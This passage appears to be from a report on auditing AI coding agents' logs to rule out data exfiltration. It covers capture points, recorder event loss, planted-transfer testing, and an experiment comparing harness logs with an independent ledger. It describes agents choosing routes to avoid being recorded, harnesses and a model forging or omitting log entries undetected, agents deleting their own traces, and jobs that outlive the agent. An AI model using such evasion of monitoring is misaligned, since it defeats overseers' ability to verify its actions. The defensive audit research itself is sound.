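The capture probability, c, is an average over the routes a leak might take, so the same software and the same empty log can give different results depending on how we assume the agent behaves. Suppose the proxy's log reveals 99% of the leaks that pass through the proxy and none of those that bypass it. If leaks are accidental and 95% of them pass through the proxy, c is about 0.94, and an empty log reduces the probability of a leak from 10% to 0.7%. If the agent chooses its route to avoid being recorded, and 80% of such leaks bypass the proxy, c falls to about 0.2 and the probability after an empty log is 8.2%. If every such leak bypasses the proxy, c is zero and the probability stays at 10%.

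In Stephens's version, a friend staying at the cabin always covers up bear tracks. Clean snow is then equally likely whether or not a bear visited, so it is no longer evidence either way. Testers can estimate c by planting known leaks, but an estimate based on accidental leaks won't apply to an agent that avoids being recorded. If the auditor can't rule out such an agent, the log has to cover every available route.

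An empty log can help an investigator even when the capture probability is low. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer observes that scientists who study the distant past draw on missing evidence even though they seldom had much chance of finding it. In Brewer's account, a gap is useful because it leads them to investigate related hypotheses. If the sandbox contains a newly installed library but the proxy's log shows no matching download, the investigator has reason to look for another route the library could have taken.

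### Two records help only if they fail separately

Suppose the harness and the proxy each miss 10% of leaks. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same leak only 1% of the time. Their combined capture probability is then 0.99, and two empty logs reduce a 10% probability of a leak to 0.11%. If they always miss the same leaks, the second log adds nothing, and the probability stays at 1.1%, the same as with one empty log. If half of each log's misses come from a shared cause, the probability is about 0.6%, roughly five times the result for unrelated failures.

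Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured the effect of a shared failure by replaying recorded agent sessions and keeping two logs, one from the software making the calls and one from the servers receiving them. In each run of the main condition, the relay programs that carried the two logs went down together for 15 to 45 seconds. The callers' log missed an average of 19% of actions and the servers' log missed 30%. If these losses had been unrelated, about 6% of actions would have been missing from both logs, but over 277 runs 17% were.

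A third record, taken from the final state of the system the agents had worked on, did not depend on the relays and showed 60% of the actions that both logs had lost. Theodoro also used the overlap between records to estimate how many actions had occurred. When the estimate used the final state along with the two logs, its range included the true number in 269 of the 277 runs, compared with only 10 when it used the logs alone. Since the experiment took both relays down on purpose, it shows how misleading logs are when they fail together, but not how often real logs do so.

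Two logging programs may still fail together even if they come from different vendors. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli call it problematic to assume that separately written safety-critical programs fail independently. An auditor of the disputed run should ask what single event could stop both records. A full disk might stop both the harness and a kernel monitor on the same machine from logging, while a proxy on another machine would keep recording.

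### Do undecidable verdicts reward poor records?

Suppose two operators' agents each made one forbidden connection. One operator keeps a complete proxy log, so the auditor finds an entry that contradicts the operator's denial. The other keeps no network log, and the auditor returns a verdict of "undecidable". The careless operator seems to have done better, so other operators might decide to record less.

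How much better depends on who has the burden of proof. In the disputed run, the operator claims that no data leaked, and an undecidable verdict leaves that claim unproven. This can harm a firm that must account for its agents to a regulator. In an experiment described in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent compiled and then discarded 219 ineligible contacts, and the only trace was a transcript that nobody kept. If asked about the agent, the firm could have produced only a folder of sent emails. The paper concludes that the main risk for such firms is "being unable to show that their agents were not rogue". The objection is much stronger when a customer has to prove that a leak occurred, since the operator then benefits from any doubt.

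One reply is to report the missing record as a separate finding. Zhao and colleagues report the server log lost in the migration separately from their verdict on the email. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (2026) similarly argues that a missing log line can mean an operator lacks the records to justify what its agent did. *EIO-Agents* (2026), a scheme for evaluating agents, has separate labels for unresolved claims, invalid evidence and incomplete evidence, so readers can distinguish a question that is hard to settle from one with missing records. This reply seems right, but the finding will have little effect unless someone was obliged to keep the record. Naming the records and their writers in advance helps create that obligation.

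The other reply is to shift the burden of proof, so that the operator loses if its records can't settle the question. Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record contains nothing on the point. The operator is usually the only party that could have kept the record, and the measured overhead of system-level monitoring is small. But a strict rule would also punish an honest operator whose disk failed, and it would give others a reason to fill gaps with false entries. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues in which some described coworkers falsifying records kept for accountability. Putting the burden on the operator is therefore safer if the operator can meet it only with records it can't write itself.

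Shifting the burden of proof changes who loses but doesn't change the probability of a leak. A missing record can also be evidence of a leak, if the record is more likely to be missing when a leak occurred. Harris and colleagues tested this kind of inference on 95 students, who rated a fictional applicant for a mathematics degree. When the applicant's maths teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, the ratings fell. The same words from a tutor who met him once a term had no reliable effect, presumably because the students didn't expect the tutor to know about his maths.

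An operator's refusal to produce a proxy log it still has can be evidence of a leak. Suppose the probability of a leak is 10%, and operators withhold such logs in 40% of cases with a leak and 10% of cases without one. A refusal then raises the probability of a leak to 31%, separately from any inference that the law allows or requires. If the log was instead destroyed by a disk failure that was equally likely with or without a leak, the probability stays at 10%, and the auditor can only report the loss.

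## How complete must the record be to rule out exfiltration?

If no leak could occur without leaving an entry, the capture probability would be 1, and an empty log would prove the operator's denial. Recording more kinds of action can't achieve this alone, because nobody can list everything that a coding agent's programs might do. The sandbox has far fewer ways out, so it is more practical to make sure that no data can pass through any of them unrecorded.

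### A component that nothing can bypass

This approach goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer even though some of them might write hostile programs. The study proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. The monitor must be tamperproof, run on every such attempt, and be small enough to test completely. Security engineers now call the second requirement complete mediation.

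Anderson adds that if the checks must stop for some program, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and has to be tamper-proof and fully testable. In one of his examples, a Honeywell computer's hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory but suspended this check while the operating system acted for the user. Security then depended on the operating system, whose 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely.

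The disputed run has a similar weak point. If the proxy doesn't record the harness's traffic with the model's provider, the auditor has to trust the harness as part of the recorder.

For the claim that no bytes left except to the package mirror and the search service, complete mediation comes down to five conditions:

- The operator has listed every exit from the sandbox. Besides ordinary web requests, these include shared folders, lookups of internet names, the link to the model's provider and the code that the agent delivers.
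- The operator closed every exit that the agent didn't need, and can show the configuration that was in force during the run.
- Something that the agent could not alter recorded each transfer through the exits that stayed open.
- Recording began before the agent started and continued without a break until nothing it had left behind could still send data.
- The records identify which agent or person made each transfer, including any sub-agent, an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work.

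Operators can easily stop recording too early. In a test by Bao and colleagues, an agent scheduled an hourly job on the computer, and the job made a connection after the agent had exited. A 40-hour record of a 40-hour run would miss a connection like that. If the operator deletes the whole sandbox when the agent finishes, the period to record has a clear end, at least for programs that stayed inside the sandbox.

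The condition about identity matters only if the records show a suspicious transfer. If nobody in the sandbox sent anything to a forbidden destination, the agent didn't either, and the auditor needn't separate its traffic from anyone else's. If a forbidden transfer appears, a shared account can make it impossible to tell who sent it, as with the fourth email in the example by Zhao and colleagues. They suggest that the gateway also record which program sent each email. Anderson's design likewise assumed that the system positively identified every user at all times.

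### What each capture point can support

None of the five capture points covers everything. The table assumes that each record contains every event it is meant to. A tool gateway here is a separate program that every tool call must pass through, so its log is better evidence than the harness's own.

| Capture point | What it records | What it misses | A denial it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model interface | The text the model received and produced, including its tool calls | Whether a command ran, and what it did | The model never asked for the email tool |
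| Tool gateway | The tool, its arguments and the result | What programs did after a call started them | No email went out through the email tool |
| Operating system | Program starts, file openings and connections | Usually the content of the data, and the reason for an action | No program in the sandbox opened the customer table |
| Network exit | Destinations, times and bytes sent | Encrypted content, local file use and often the program responsible | Nothing left except to the permitted destinations |
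| Receiving system | What arrived there, and under which account | Everything sent elsewhere | Nobody used the agent's password on this service |

Bao et al. and Zheng et al. both capture the model's conversation on the agent's machine by attaching probes to the software library that encrypts it. The probes copy text before the library encrypts it or after the library decrypts it, so they miss traffic that uses a different library. Bao et al.'s tool also keeps at most about 128 kB of each captured piece and marks the pieces it cuts short. Without those marks, an auditor could mistake a partial conversation for a complete one.

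The usefulness of a tool gateway's log depends on which fields it keeps. Zhao and colleagues point out that a draft standard for agent identity from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. These include the action requested but not arguments such as the recipient. A gateway log with only those fields could show that the agent sent no email, but if the agent did send some, the log could not show that they all stayed within the company.

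Operating-system records cover much more of what programs do, but someone has to choose which programs to record. AgentSight, a tool by Zheng and colleagues, keeps events only from the agent's process and its descendants. In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. The tool recorded the whole chain, from fetching the page to the transfer, in 521 events.

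*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows data through files, even to programs that the agent did not start. Its recorder marks the agent's processes, then any file that a marked process writes, then any program that reads a marked file. In one test, a script started by the agent wrote a file and renamed it, and an independent program on the same machine later read it. The agent's application-level trace ended before that point, but the kernel record contained the whole chain.

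Missing marks are more dangerous than extra ones when trying to rule out exfiltration, because they can hide a leak. Agent-Warden marks a parent process when its child ends, even if no data passed between them, which can only cause a false alarm. But its marks on files disappear when the computer restarts and can disappear when it runs short of memory, and the tool does not yet follow data through pipes between programs or through network connections. An absence of marks therefore shows at most that the data did not spread by the channels the tool follows. Bao and colleagues, whose tool spreads labels in a similar way, have not yet measured how often it misses a link.

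Logs recorded at the network exit are the best evidence that an agent did not contact a particular destination, because the recorder can sit outside the sandbox and has only a few kinds of event to record. They provide little evidence about whether an agent misused a password. Someone who obtained the password could log in from anywhere, so an operator who wants to rule out misuse needs the login records of every service that accepts it.

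### Making gaps visible

The auditor also has to know whether the recorder was working throughout. Sequence numbers reveal entries that went missing after the recorder wrote them. If the proxy numbered its entries from 1 to 624 and the archive has no entry 410, someone deleted it or the system lost it on the way to the archive. The proxy also has to write a closing entry with the total, so that the auditor can tell whether entries are missing from the end of the log.

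A heartbeat is an entry that a recorder writes at fixed intervals to show that it is running. One every ten seconds would produce 14,400 over the 40 hours, and a missing one would reveal an outage. An outage that fell between two heartbeats would go unnoticed, though, and at 100 megabits per second the 50 MB customer table would take only four seconds to send. If the operator limits the sandbox to 1 megabit per second, no more than 1.25 MB can leave in ten seconds.

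A stricter solution is to make recording part of the mediation, so that the proxy forwards a request only after saving its log entry. If the recorder fails, traffic stops, and complaints about the outage alert the operator.

A recorder can also drop individual events while its heartbeat continues. Linux's auditing system therefore counts the events it failed to process, and Linux Audit's *Tuning auditd* advises administrators to check that the count is at or close to zero. To rule out exfiltration, the count must be exactly zero, because a single lost entry could be the record of the connection that sent the data out.

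Another check is to make entries come in pairs. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes this for AI systems that refuse to generate harmful content. The document is an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, which has not endorsed it, and it lists no known outside implementations. The system must record an attempt before it begins to assess a request, and must later record exactly one outcome: a refusal, a generation or an error. For any finished period:

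attempts = refusals + generations + errors

The proxy in the disputed run could do the same with connections. Suppose it recorded 312 attempts and 312 outcomes: 300 forwarded, 11 refused and one failed with an error. If the proxy had crashed while handling a request, that attempt would have no outcome. Comparing totals is not enough, because they would still match if one attempt had no outcome and another had two. Kamimura therefore requires each outcome to carry the identifier of its attempt.

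If an installation script opens a connection that never reaches the proxy, the proxy records neither an attempt nor an outcome, so the log still has 312 of each and every pair matches. Kamimura acknowledges that the scheme can't detect a system that bypasses logging. Deleting an attempt together with its outcome also leaves a balanced log, with 311 of each, and the count won't reveal the deletion unless an outside party already holds the original total. An earlier version of the draft stated that recording attempts first "prevents" selective logging. The October 2026 version says instead that the rule makes an attempt with no outcome detectable. Matching counts are a good test of whether every recorded attempt has a recorded outcome, but they can't replace complete mediation.

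### Recorders that lose events under load

Recorders in the operating system can lose events when busy programs produce them faster than the recorder can save them. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich measured these losses with test programs that performed a known number of operations. One imitated a mail server handling many small files, and another repeatedly started the same tiny program. Among research recorders, CamFlow lost about 66% of the file creations and deletions in the mail-server test, and PROVBPF lost about 98%. Sysdig, a widely used tool, captured everything only when the researchers slowed the test programs to about a third of their normal speed. Linux's own audit service lost nothing, but the programs ran five to eight times slower.

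In the same year's larger tests on up to 12 processor cores, Sysdig lost over 95% of events in the worst case. The researchers' own recorder, eAudit, lost none in any of seven tests, including one that produced about 17 million operations a second. eAudit gathers events in small batches before passing them on, and a version without batching lost more than half of the events in many of the tests. The losses are therefore an engineering problem, not an inherent limit on kernel records.

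Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, found similar losses with a program that generated as many events as possible for 30 seconds. Sysdig lost about a third of the events on a machine with one core and nearly 99% on one with 32. They also found that Linux's audit service lost nearly everything once the load reached 1% of its maximum. The same service lost nothing in the tests by Sekar and colleagues, but they had tried every relevant setting and kept the best. The workloads also differed, so the results may be compatible, but an auditor clearly can't infer the loss rate from the tool alone.

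The losses are also far from random, because events from a busy application can crowd out those from a quiet one. Jiang and colleagues ran two web applications on one server, put heavy traffic on the first, and then made an unauthorised connection to the second. In 120 trials with Linux's default settings, Sysdig and Linux's audit service never recorded the unauthorised connection, and LTTng missed it in 107. The researchers' own recorder, NoDrop, captured it every time. NoDrop makes each program use its own share of the processor to save its own events, and applications ran about 6.6% slower with it than with no recorder.

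A coding agent's ordinary work can produce such bursts, although not every heavy job does. When Sekar and colleagues compiled the Linux kernel, which is mostly calculation, Sysdig lost almost no events, but two other tools still lost a significant share. These figures are now two or three years old. Zheng, Bao, Cui and their colleagues report how much their newer agent recorders slow programs down, but not how many events the recorders lose under heavy load.

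A crash creates another gap, because recent events may still be in memory. Sekar and colleagues found that Sysdig and the Linux audit service held between 50,000 and 90,000 unsaved records, about a second of activity, while eAudit held several hundred. If the disputed run ended in a crash, its last second deserves particular attention.

All this favours a narrow record over a broad one. A recorder that saves every file operation may handle millions of events and lose a few thousand, any of which might be the one that matters. A proxy that handles only 312 attempts can avoid such losses, so its record could be complete for the claim about destinations. The larger record is far more detailed, but its missing events make that claim impossible to settle.

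### Testing with planted transfers

An auditor can test a recorder by seeding it, which means making known transfers and checking whether each one appears in the log. Suppose the auditor plants 300 transfers and finds all 300. If the recorder really missed 1% of transfers, the probability of such a perfect result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. More exactly, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate m is the solution of:

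(1 − m)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 1%

If the recorder catches every planted transfer, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3 divided by the number planted, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 transfers. If it misses one of 300, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%, but the auditor should find out why, since the same fault may affect a whole class of transfers.

The calculation assumes that the planted transfers resemble the real ones. If all 300 went through the proxy, the result applies only to transfers through the proxy, not to those through shared folders. If the auditor divides them equally among six routes, each route gets 50, and the upper bound for each is 5.8%. Similarly, transfers planted on an idle machine can't be used to estimate losses during a heavy compilation.

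Cui and colleagues ran their file example 30 times with each of two versions of the recorder on each of two kinds of processor, and found the complete chain every time. For each combination, 30 successes in 30 runs are still consistent with a miss rate of up to 9.5%. All the runs repeated the same chain, so the results show that the recorder reliably captures that chain, but not that it captures 90% of the ways an agent might move data.

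Anderson had the same reservation about "tiger teams", groups of experts who tested computers by trying to break into them. He argued that if a team failed, the system's security remained unknown, because the result depended so much on who was on the team. Every team he knew of had succeeded. Seeding shows whether the recorder works at the exits on the list. It can't find an exit that the tester never thought of, so it can't replace the list or the evidence that the operator closed the exits.

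Planting test transfers during the run tests the recorder the operator relies on. If the auditor plants them in a rebuilt sandbox after the customer table has appeared for sale, the result describes the rebuilt sandbox, which may have different software and settings. Transfers planted during the run work best if the people who maintain the log don't know which ones they are.

Zhao and colleagues propose testing the auditors too. The tester would plant known violations, then remove fields, delete whole records, or shorten a log and sign it again. Auditors would score points for correct verdicts, including "undecidable" where the evidence was missing.

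### Records that expire

A record that is complete when a run ends may no longer exist when someone asks about it. In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at US government departments and other organisations. That September, Microsoft said the group had most probably taken the key from a copy of a computer's memory, which was saved when a system crashed in April 2021 and later moved to a network the hackers could reach. But Microsoft had no logs with specific evidence of the theft, because under its retention policies it had not kept them that long.

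The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the case, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had also found no memory copy that contained it. Without the logs, the company could not confirm its explanation or rule out the alternatives.

The crash took place about 26 months before the intrusion was discovered in June 2023. Kamimura suggests keeping records for at least six months in a basic system, two years where regulations require record-keeping, and five years where the need for assurance is greatest. Only the five-year minimum would have covered the crash. An auditor of the disputed run should check the date of the oldest surviving entry before searching the log, because a search of a log that starts after the run will always find nothing.

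### The minimum record for each claim

The five statements that the operator might make differ greatly in what they require:

| Claim | Minimum record | Storage | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never called the email tool | Every tool call, from a gateway that the agent can't bypass | 2,000 short entries | Low, if the log keeps only tool names |
| The agent sent nothing to a particular file-sharing site | Every outgoing connection, with its destination | Well under 1 MB | Low to moderate, since destinations can reveal what people are working on |
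| No bytes left except to the mirror and the search service | The same connections, plus the list of exits and evidence that the others were closed | Well under 1 MB | The same |
| No protected information left by any route | Every opening of the table, if the agent had no need of it. Otherwise, everything that left, which gives only an upper bound | From a few megabytes to hundreds of gigabytes | High, since the log may contain customer data |
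| The agent never tried to leak the table | Refused requests, the contents of deleted files and the model's full conversation, and even these can't settle intent | Potentially the largest | Highest |

The claim about protected information varies so much because opening a file is different from reading it. The recorder can show that no program opened the table by logging only file openings, but to show that programs read no more than 200 kB of it, the recorder must log the size of every read. A program can read a memory-mapped file without a separate system call for each piece, so the safe course is to count such a file as read in full.

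A complete record of file operations can be enormous. Sekar and colleagues found that three minutes of their mail-server test produced 9 GB of log with Sysdig and more with the other tools. Assuming that an ordinary computer is a tenth as busy on average, they estimated over 400 GB a day. At that rate, the disputed run would produce about 720 GB, or 72 GB in eAudit's format, which is ten times more compact. This record would not contain the data that the programs read and wrote. The proxy's 624 entries, at 500 bytes each, would take 312 kB. An operator could easily keep them for five years, even if it had to delete the file record after a month.

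For the more ambitious claims, privacy is probably a greater obstacle than storage. A log with the full text of every request would hold a second copy of any customer rows the agent leaked. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an independent record keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. This works well if the operator has fixed its claims in advance, but an unexpected question after an incident may depend on a field that nobody kept.

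Kamimura's draft forbids storing the original prompt and keeps only its fingerprint. A fingerprint hides text only if the text is hard to guess. The mirror has 500,000 packages, so anyone with the log could compute the fingerprint of every package name in seconds and see which ones the agent had requested. The agent's searches are harder to guess, so fingerprints hide them better, but this also prevents the auditor from checking them for customer names.

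## What does comparison with an independent record reveal?

An auditor who doubts that a log is complete can compare it with another record of the same run. If an action appears in only one of them, either the other is incomplete or somebody made the entry up. The usefulness of the comparison depends on who wrote the two records.

The easiest comparison to make is between the harness's log and the agent's own account of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) makes this comparison for 5,851 real coding sessions. The agents' final messages to their users mentioned about one logged action in eleven. About 5% of the claims in those messages were negative, such as "I did not modify the config". The researchers counted a negative claim as supported if no logged action touched the file it named. This is the closed-world assumption again, and it works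 only if the harness's log is complete.

Checking the harness's log itself requires recording the run from outside the harness. Dai and colleagues did this for *Hearsay*, which found no independently checkable record in any of sixteen agent frameworks.

### Five harnesses and a ledger

The experiment used five harnesses. Programmers use aider, cline and opencode for everyday work, while SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent are research tools. Of the fourteen programming tasks, eight recreated failures from real software incidents and six came from a public collection of bugs in open-source projects. Each harness attempted every task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, making 140 runs, and twice more with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three of the harnesses then did a total of 84 runs with GPT-5.5. No run lasted more than seven minutes.

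During every run, software outside the harness kept an independent record, called the ledger, at two points. At the model interface, a proxy logged every request from the harness and every reply from the model, adding about a millisecond to each call. In the sandbox, a monitor logged every process that started and every file that changed. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this approach boundary interception and distinguishes it from logging code built into the agent. The ledger is a hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest row.

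### Gaps in the harnesses' own logs

The ledger exposed a fault in SWE-agent's record-keeping that nobody had planted. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply, requests a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. GPT-5.5 sent 412 tool calls through SWE-agent, and 37 of them were missing from the saved records. The gaps affected 19 of the 28 runs, but the records still looked complete and orderly.

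SWE-agent had refused at least 35 of the 37 calls, so those commands presumably never ran. An operator with only these logs could be right that the agent did not run a given command, but would have no basis for saying that the model never issued it. Gaps like this were rare elsewhere. Of 365 unaltered records that Dai and colleagues compared with the ledger, 33 would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

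They also tested whether a hash chain would help by adding one to aider's log and then making aider falsify the log. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a paragraph claiming that every test had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs because aider computed it over the falsified log.

The researchers graded how each of the sixteen frameworks keeps the record of a session, on a scale from 0 to 4. Fourteen scored 0 because they keep no lasting record, or rewrite or delete it in normal use. Aider and one other scored 1 because their records only grow, but the harness alone writes them. None reached 2, which requires a second writer outside the harness. Claude Code was not among the sixteen because its source code isn't public.

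### Can a careful reader spot a false log?

An experienced investigator might hope to notice that something is missing. To test this, the researchers took 115 logs from the Sonnet runs and made a copy of each with one entry removed, changed or invented. They refined the alterations until Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Three language models and a human panel then judged the logs one at a time:

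| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Untouched logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also rejected two in five of the untouched logs. Sonnet 5 did best overall, but even its approval is weak evidence that a log is untouched, because it passed 95% of the untouched logs and 51% of the altered ones.

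Omissions matter most when a log is used to show that an agent did not do something, and they were especially hard to detect. The researchers gave Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek the logs that aider had falsified, along with honest logs, and asked directly whether each was a faithful account. Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 logs with the invented paragraph but only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, and it also flagged 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones.

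The same models correctly identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of the Sonnet runs. But when asked which of the passages they quoted had support beyond the agent's own words, they overstated the share by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who uses a model to read logs should therefore be suspicious of its confidence in the evidence it quotes.

### Comparing the records in both directions

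Dai and colleagues left the comparison with the ledger to a short program, which works like this:

1. It splits the harness's log into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output.
2. It searches the log for each unit in the ledger's record of model traffic. A unit that is in the ledger but not in the log is an omission.
3. It searches the ledger for each unit in the log. A unit that is in the log but not in the ledger is one that the harness invented or changed.
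4. It discards findings covered by a list of exemptions, for text that a harness has a legitimate reason to write itself.

Suppose the model in the disputed run sent a command to upload a file, and the harness left the command out of its log. The search from ledger to log would reveal the omission. If the harness also inserted a harmless command to fill the gap, the search from log to ledger would show that the model never sent it.

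An auditor usually has one log, with no clean original beside it, so the main tests gave the program one log at a time:

| Runs | Omissions found | Changes found | Inventions found | Total | Untouched logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the original exemptions |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
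| GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses, added later | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The last column counts flags raised by the log-to-ledger search. The ledger-to-log search also flagged 15 of the 84 untouched GPT-5.5 logs, but these flags were for real omissions by SWE-agent. One figure depends on a later correction, because the scoring script written in advance could not read opencode's database export properly. The script found only 3 of opencode's 8 omissions, and a corrected reading found all 8.

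Across the three rows, the program found 93 of 95 omissions. The method used earlier for planted transfers gives a 95% upper bound of about 6.5% on its miss rate. However, the researchers had removed only text that passed between the harness and the model, and the ledger already contained that text. The result therefore measures how well the program compares two records, but not how much of an agent's activity the ledger captures.

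### False alarms and the price of exemptions

On the DeepSeek runs, the program at first flagged 37 of the 115 untouched logs. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness logs the output of a run's last tool call but never sends it to the model, so the output doesn't appear in the ledger's record of model traffic. The researchers had already exempted this output for one log format, and they extended the exemption to two more after seeing the alarms. With that and a few other additions, only one false flag remained, but they had fitted the rules partly to the logs they were testing.

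To remedy this, the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first GPT-5.5 run, and the program flagged none of the 84 untouched logs. To check that the rules weren't too lenient to flag anything, they also compared 199 untouched logs from both sets with the ledger of a different task, and the program flagged every one.

Each exemption also creates a place to hide a false entry. The only change that the program missed in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs replaced "FAILED" with "PASSED" in a run's last tool output, which the rules exempted from checking.

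### An attacker with the rules, and a harness that misled the model

The researchers next gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add an invented entry to each of 50 logs without the program detecting it. It tried again on 50 more. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 repeated something the model really had said elsewhere in the run, and all of them passed because the program checked only whether a statement was in the ledger, not how many times it appeared there.

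A stricter version lets each ledger entry account for only one entry in the log. It still had a loophole for repeated messages, which the researchers closed with a one-line change after the first round. In the second round, the attacker knew about the change and failed in all 50 attempts. However, the stricter version wrongly flagged 2 of 21 untouched cline logs that the original rules had passed. The attacker never tried to hide an omission, which someone protecting a false denial would need to do.

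A harness can defeat the comparison of model traffic by giving the model the same false output that it writes in the log. On 14 runs of mini-SWE-agent, the researchers inserted code that replaced the output of a failed test with a pass before either the model or the log received it. The false result also entered the ledger, as part of the next request to the model. The sandbox monitor caught the change because it had recorded the test's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, and that number meant failure. This check flagged all 11 runs in which a failed test was reported as a pass, and none of 14 ordinary runs.

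In two of the runs, the software was still broken at the end. Sonnet 5 judged both correctly from the log alone, but said the fault was fixed when it also had the ledger. An auditor should therefore know which rows of an independent record are based on what the harness reported and which on what a process did.

### Why agreement does not prove completeness

Suppose an installation script in the disputed run read the customer table and sent it to an outside server. The harness's log and the ledger's record of model traffic would both contain the installation command and whatever the script printed. The sandbox monitor would have logged the processes the script started, but not its file reads or network connections. The two records would agree even though neither contained the leak.

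For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers closed every exit except the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. *Airlock* (2026), a more recent sandbox design, records network activity directly in a ledger written outside the agent's workload. Each connection has an entry, and a new encrypted web connection can open only after a remote log has accepted its entry. A record like this would be much more useful for the disputed run than a faithful copy of the agent's conversation.

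The comparison in *Hearsay* also searches only the ledger's model traffic for omissions, because a harness's log normally has no entries to match against the ledger's records of individual processes and file changes. It ignores units under 20 characters, so it would skip "cat customers.csv", a 17-character command that prints a whole file. On the Sonnet runs, the search from ledger to log missed 12 alterations because the original text still appeared elsewhere in the log.

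Two records can miss the same actions even if different programs write them. In one of Theodoro's tests, an agent could run a script of many operations through a single tool call, and it took 86% of its 1,283 actions that way. The harness's log and a gateway's log each recorded one call per script, so comparing them would have revealed no discrepancy. Theodoro's statistical estimate of the missing actions also became less reliable. Its 95% range contained the true number in only 76% of trials, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. Giving each scripted action its own record restored the figure to 95%.

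The estimate did much worse when losses were more common among actions that the third record, the final state of the system, could not show. Raising the loss of those actions by a fifth cut the figure to 19%. An agent that hid particular actions could produce this pattern.

### From seven minutes to forty hours

The GPT-5.5 runs averaged about eight model calls each, while the disputed run had 2,000 tool calls. A 40-hour run may need restarts, sub-agents and many summaries of the conversation, all of which the experiment hardly tested. Harnesses ask the model for these summaries to shorten long conversations, and two of aider's logs were missing one. A single research team ran every sandbox and wrote both the alterations and the rules for finding them, and there seems to be no published replication yet.

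The experiment also treated the harness as the adversary, although an agent with access to the log file could tamper with it too. Theodoro cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their own traces, sometimes without being asked. The ledger should expose such deletions as long as the agent can't reach it.

Independent evidence shows that logs can contain actions the agent never took. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined 2,334 public records of agents handling airline bookings. To score a run, the grading software replayed the correct actions through the same environment the agent had used, and the environment added them to the agent's list. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of the records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record listed a full set of correct calls. The maintainers reproduced the fault and posted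 a warning but left the archived records unchanged.

A damaging entry in the operator's own log therefore does not always prove that the agent took the recorded action. Before accepting that the entry contradicts a denial, the auditor should look for the same action in a record that the harness did not write.

### A signed log can still be false

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe more generally what a record should show an auditor: what happened, in what context, whether the action complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Like Zhao and colleagues, they allow a verdict of "undecidable" when the record lacks the necessary information.

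They propose measuring a log by the share of relevant actions it includes, but calculating that share requires knowing how many actions there were. They acknowledge that their measure for the stages of a run, such as retries and approvals, has a similar problem because it can't distinguish a stage that did not occur from one that nobody recorded. They suggest marking the start and end of each stage, which has the same limit as pairing attempts with outcomes.

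Their integrity scale scores logs very differently from the one in *Hearsay*. It runs from 0 for an unprotected log to 3 for a signed one, which ranks highest because outsiders can verify it without relying on the original system. The logs that aider falsified would score 2 because they had a hash chain, and would have scored 3 if aider had signed them. On the *Hearsay* scale they would score 1, signed or not, because aider was the only writer. The *Hearsay* scale is better for judging a denial, because a signature doesn't show that the log is complete.

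Nian and colleagues show that recording tool calls at a gateway adds little delay. Their software, Aegis, checks each call before it runs and signs a record of it, which took a median of 8.3 milliseconds. The disputed run made 2,000 calls, so this would add about 17 seconds to its 40 hours. Their evidence that existing agent projects are unlikely to produce trustworthy logs is less direct, because they infer it from 617 security weaknesses they counted in six open-source projects. All the tools are their own, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

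They also suggest that developers publish an "Auditability Card" with answers to six questions about their logs, including what protects the record from modification and what happens when logs are missing. A developer could answer all six without disclosing who controls the software that writes the record, so it would be sensible to add a seventh question about that.

### If the operator controls both records

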